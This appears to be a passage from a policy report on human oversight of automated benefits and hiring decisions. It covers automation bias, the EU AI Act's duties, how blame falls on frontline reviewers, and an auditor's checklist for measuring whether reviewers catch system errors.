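Under Green's scheme, the degree of automation would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Entitlement to a benefit mostly follows fixed rules, so the scheme would favour mainly automatic decisions for straightforward claims, where the system is rarely wrong. People would decide irregular claims unless research showed that the system helped them do so.

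Under this proposal, an agency would in effect have to know its reviewers' catch rate before relying on them. The silent trial described earlier would provide part of the evidence, but it would take about 244 hours of specialists' time, which a large office can spare and a small town may not be able to. Laboratory results can also differ from practice, so Green wants agencies to keep monitoring after approval. Leaving decisions to people while the tests continue also means more mistakes in the meantime if those people are less accurate than the software.

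### When a reviewer can do the job

Sarah Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). According to EDPS's summary of their conditions for effective oversight, the reviewer must have the means to intervene, access to the information needed to judge the output, and enough agency to act on her judgement. She must also have "fitting intentions", meaning that she is trying to prevent harm.

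At least one of these conditions was missing in many of the failures described so far. Polish advisers lacked agency, Post Office auditors lacked independent information, and Robodebt's targets distorted its staff's intentions. Intentions may be the easiest condition to overlook. In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some advised by a system designed to be fair and some by one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair system's advice than the other's, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

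Sterz's conditions are more useful for explaining why a reviewer failed than for predicting that she will succeed. Dratsch's radiologists could see the X-rays and reject the suggested ratings, and they had no obvious reason to want a wrong answer. Yet when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced gave the correct rating less than half the time. So an office that meets all of Sterz's conditions still has to measure how often its reviewers catch the system's errors.

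#### More than one layer

Gaube and colleagues reply that a reviewer should never be the only safeguard. They divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone such as the benefits official corrects individual outputs. In the systemic layer, specialists or developers look for patterns and change the system. In the compliance layer, someone enforces the law and the organisation's contracts, for example by requiring a supplier to retrain a model. If the official can't find out why a wage was doubled, she can report it to people who can.

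This is closer to Green's position than it first appears, because he objects to relying on a person at the moment of decision and wants institutions to do more. Extra layers of oversight can also create problems. Working through a hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found that two people with formal oversight duties might each leave the work to the other.

People at different layers of oversight also have to communicate. In the opinion article *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that reviewers develop their judgement through contact with colleagues, developers and the people they decide about, and that a confident-looking score may discourage them from asking a colleague. She doesn't measure this effect, but there is some support for her view from Britain, Michigan and Arkansas, where the pattern of errors became clear only after somebody brought separate cases together.

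#### Reasons other than accuracy

Some people would want a human decision even if it were no more accurate. One reason is dignity, since a claimant may feel that the state should not take away her income unless someone has heard her side and can respond to it. Another is accountability, because a person can give reasons, answer questions in court and lose their job for acting dishonestly. Green cites the researcher Reuben Binns for the view that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. Green also accepts, citing the law professor Aziz Huq, that a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

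These are good reasons to have a person hear a disputed case, but they don't do much to justify requiring an official's signature. An official who never opens the file doesn't listen to the claimant and has no reasons of her own to give. Human decisions may also harm other claimants, since the office would make about 100 more errors a month if officials decided every claim. The office could respect most people's dignity with less harm by giving every refused claimant an easy way to speak to someone who can change the decision.

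### Can a court enforce awareness?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the AI Act's duty on automation bias is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Because the Act doesn't mention the opposite tendency to reject good advice, they suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human autonomy even if this led to some human error.

The duty also falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the deployer sets the workload, the training and the consequences of disagreeing with the system. Even if the provider put a notice about automation bias on the screen, the office could still allow only 58 seconds per file. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice shouldn't be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also think Article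 26 plausibly obliges the deployer to deal with the causes it controls.

Proving a breach would be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong decision rarely shows that a reviewer was biased, because she may have weighed the evidence and made an ordinary mistake. Re-creating the conditions in an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material and when reviewers made their decisions.

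The experts would also need to know which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer and colleagues in which a provider's fairness limit for hiring software requires women's selection rate to be at least 80% of men's. An employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the figure is 75%, which breaches the limit. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer may reasonably consider the process fair. If people disagree about whether the output was wrong, nobody can prove that the reviewer was wrong to accept it.

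The benefits office could produce better evidence than most, because it knows the right decision for each file in which it seeded an error. To separate automation bias from other causes of mistakes, it could give the same files to a second group of officials without the system's recommendation. If 75% of officials decide the files correctly without the recommendation and 50% with it, the recommendation is probably misleading them. If both groups score 50%, the officials are more likely to lack time or evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier describe testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers will require it for every high-risk system. They propose instead that the technical standards under the Act refer to the current state of research.

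An organisation can meet the AI Act's requirements and still make decisions that fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a lender could train its staff about automation bias but still base its refusals so heavily on a score that the article applies.

### The person who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, described how a reviewer can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when a complex system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having had little control over the system, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

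After the Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver was charged and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. According to Green, the police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

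In both cases the person blamed had done something wrong. The driver was watching television, and a detective who knows that almost every match is false should look for other evidence before arresting anyone. But Uber decided how to supervise its drivers, and police leaders decided to use a system with that record. Punishing only the driver or the detective leaves those decisions in place for whoever has the job next. EDPS recommends that investigators looking into a missed alert also ask how many alerts the operator was receiving and whether the procedures helped her respond in time.

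The benefits official is in a similar position. If a family loses its home after a wrongful refusal, her signature is on the file, but the name of the manager who allowed her 58 seconds is not. Before blaming her, the office should find out how often her colleagues catch errors of that kind. If they catch only one in ten, missing one is weak evidence against her. It is fairer to ask her why she approved the refusal if they catch nine in ten and the log shows that she never opened the payslip.

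### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor can't learn much from a policy stating that "a professional always makes the decision". She should ask the benefits office for evidence of what its officials do:

| Subject | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The written power to override, the steps involved and private interviews with officials | Approval takes one click, but an override takes a ten-minute note or a supervisor's consent |
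| Time per case | The time spent on each file, not only the average | Many approvals came faster than anyone could read the evidence |
| Independent information | A log of the documents opened and where they came from | The official saw only the system's own summary |
| Catch rate | Results from seeded errors and reopened files, with the false-rejection rate | The office can supply only an agreement or override rate |
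| Response to objections | The history of each objection, from the official's note to the final decision | Supervisors restored the system's answer without checking the file |

The average review time can be misleading. If officials spend one minute on each of 500 irregular claims and 23 minutes on each of the other 500, they average the 12 minutes a proper check is supposed to take, but they have barely looked at half of the files. Logs are also limited because an official can open a payslip without reading it, especially if she knows the software is recording her. The catch rate is better evidence that the review works, and the logs help to explain a low catch rate.

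An agreement rate is a weak substitute, as the Polish and Catalan figures showed. EDPS also cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases.

The auditor needs some independence from the office. EDPS recommends regular external audits and describes Johann Laux's proposals for building distrust into oversight. His proposals include rotating the people who supervise a system, so that they don't grow too close to the organisation, and publishing the results of tests on how well the oversight works. Published results would let claimants and their lawyers judge whether an official's approval is a meaningful check.

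What happens after officials object usually gets too little attention. In the earlier example, officials object to 135 irregular decisions a month, and 93 of the objections are right. Suppose the auditor traces 50 of the 135 and finds that supervisors restored the system's answer in 30 without looking at the documents. The officials' catch rate would still be 60%, but most of the errors they caught would have gone through anyway.

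She should also check whether the office looked beyond each disputed file. One objection might concern a wage that the software had doubled. If the office corrected that claim but did not report the fault to anyone who could fix it, the other 39 people wrongly refused that month for the same reason would still be without their money.
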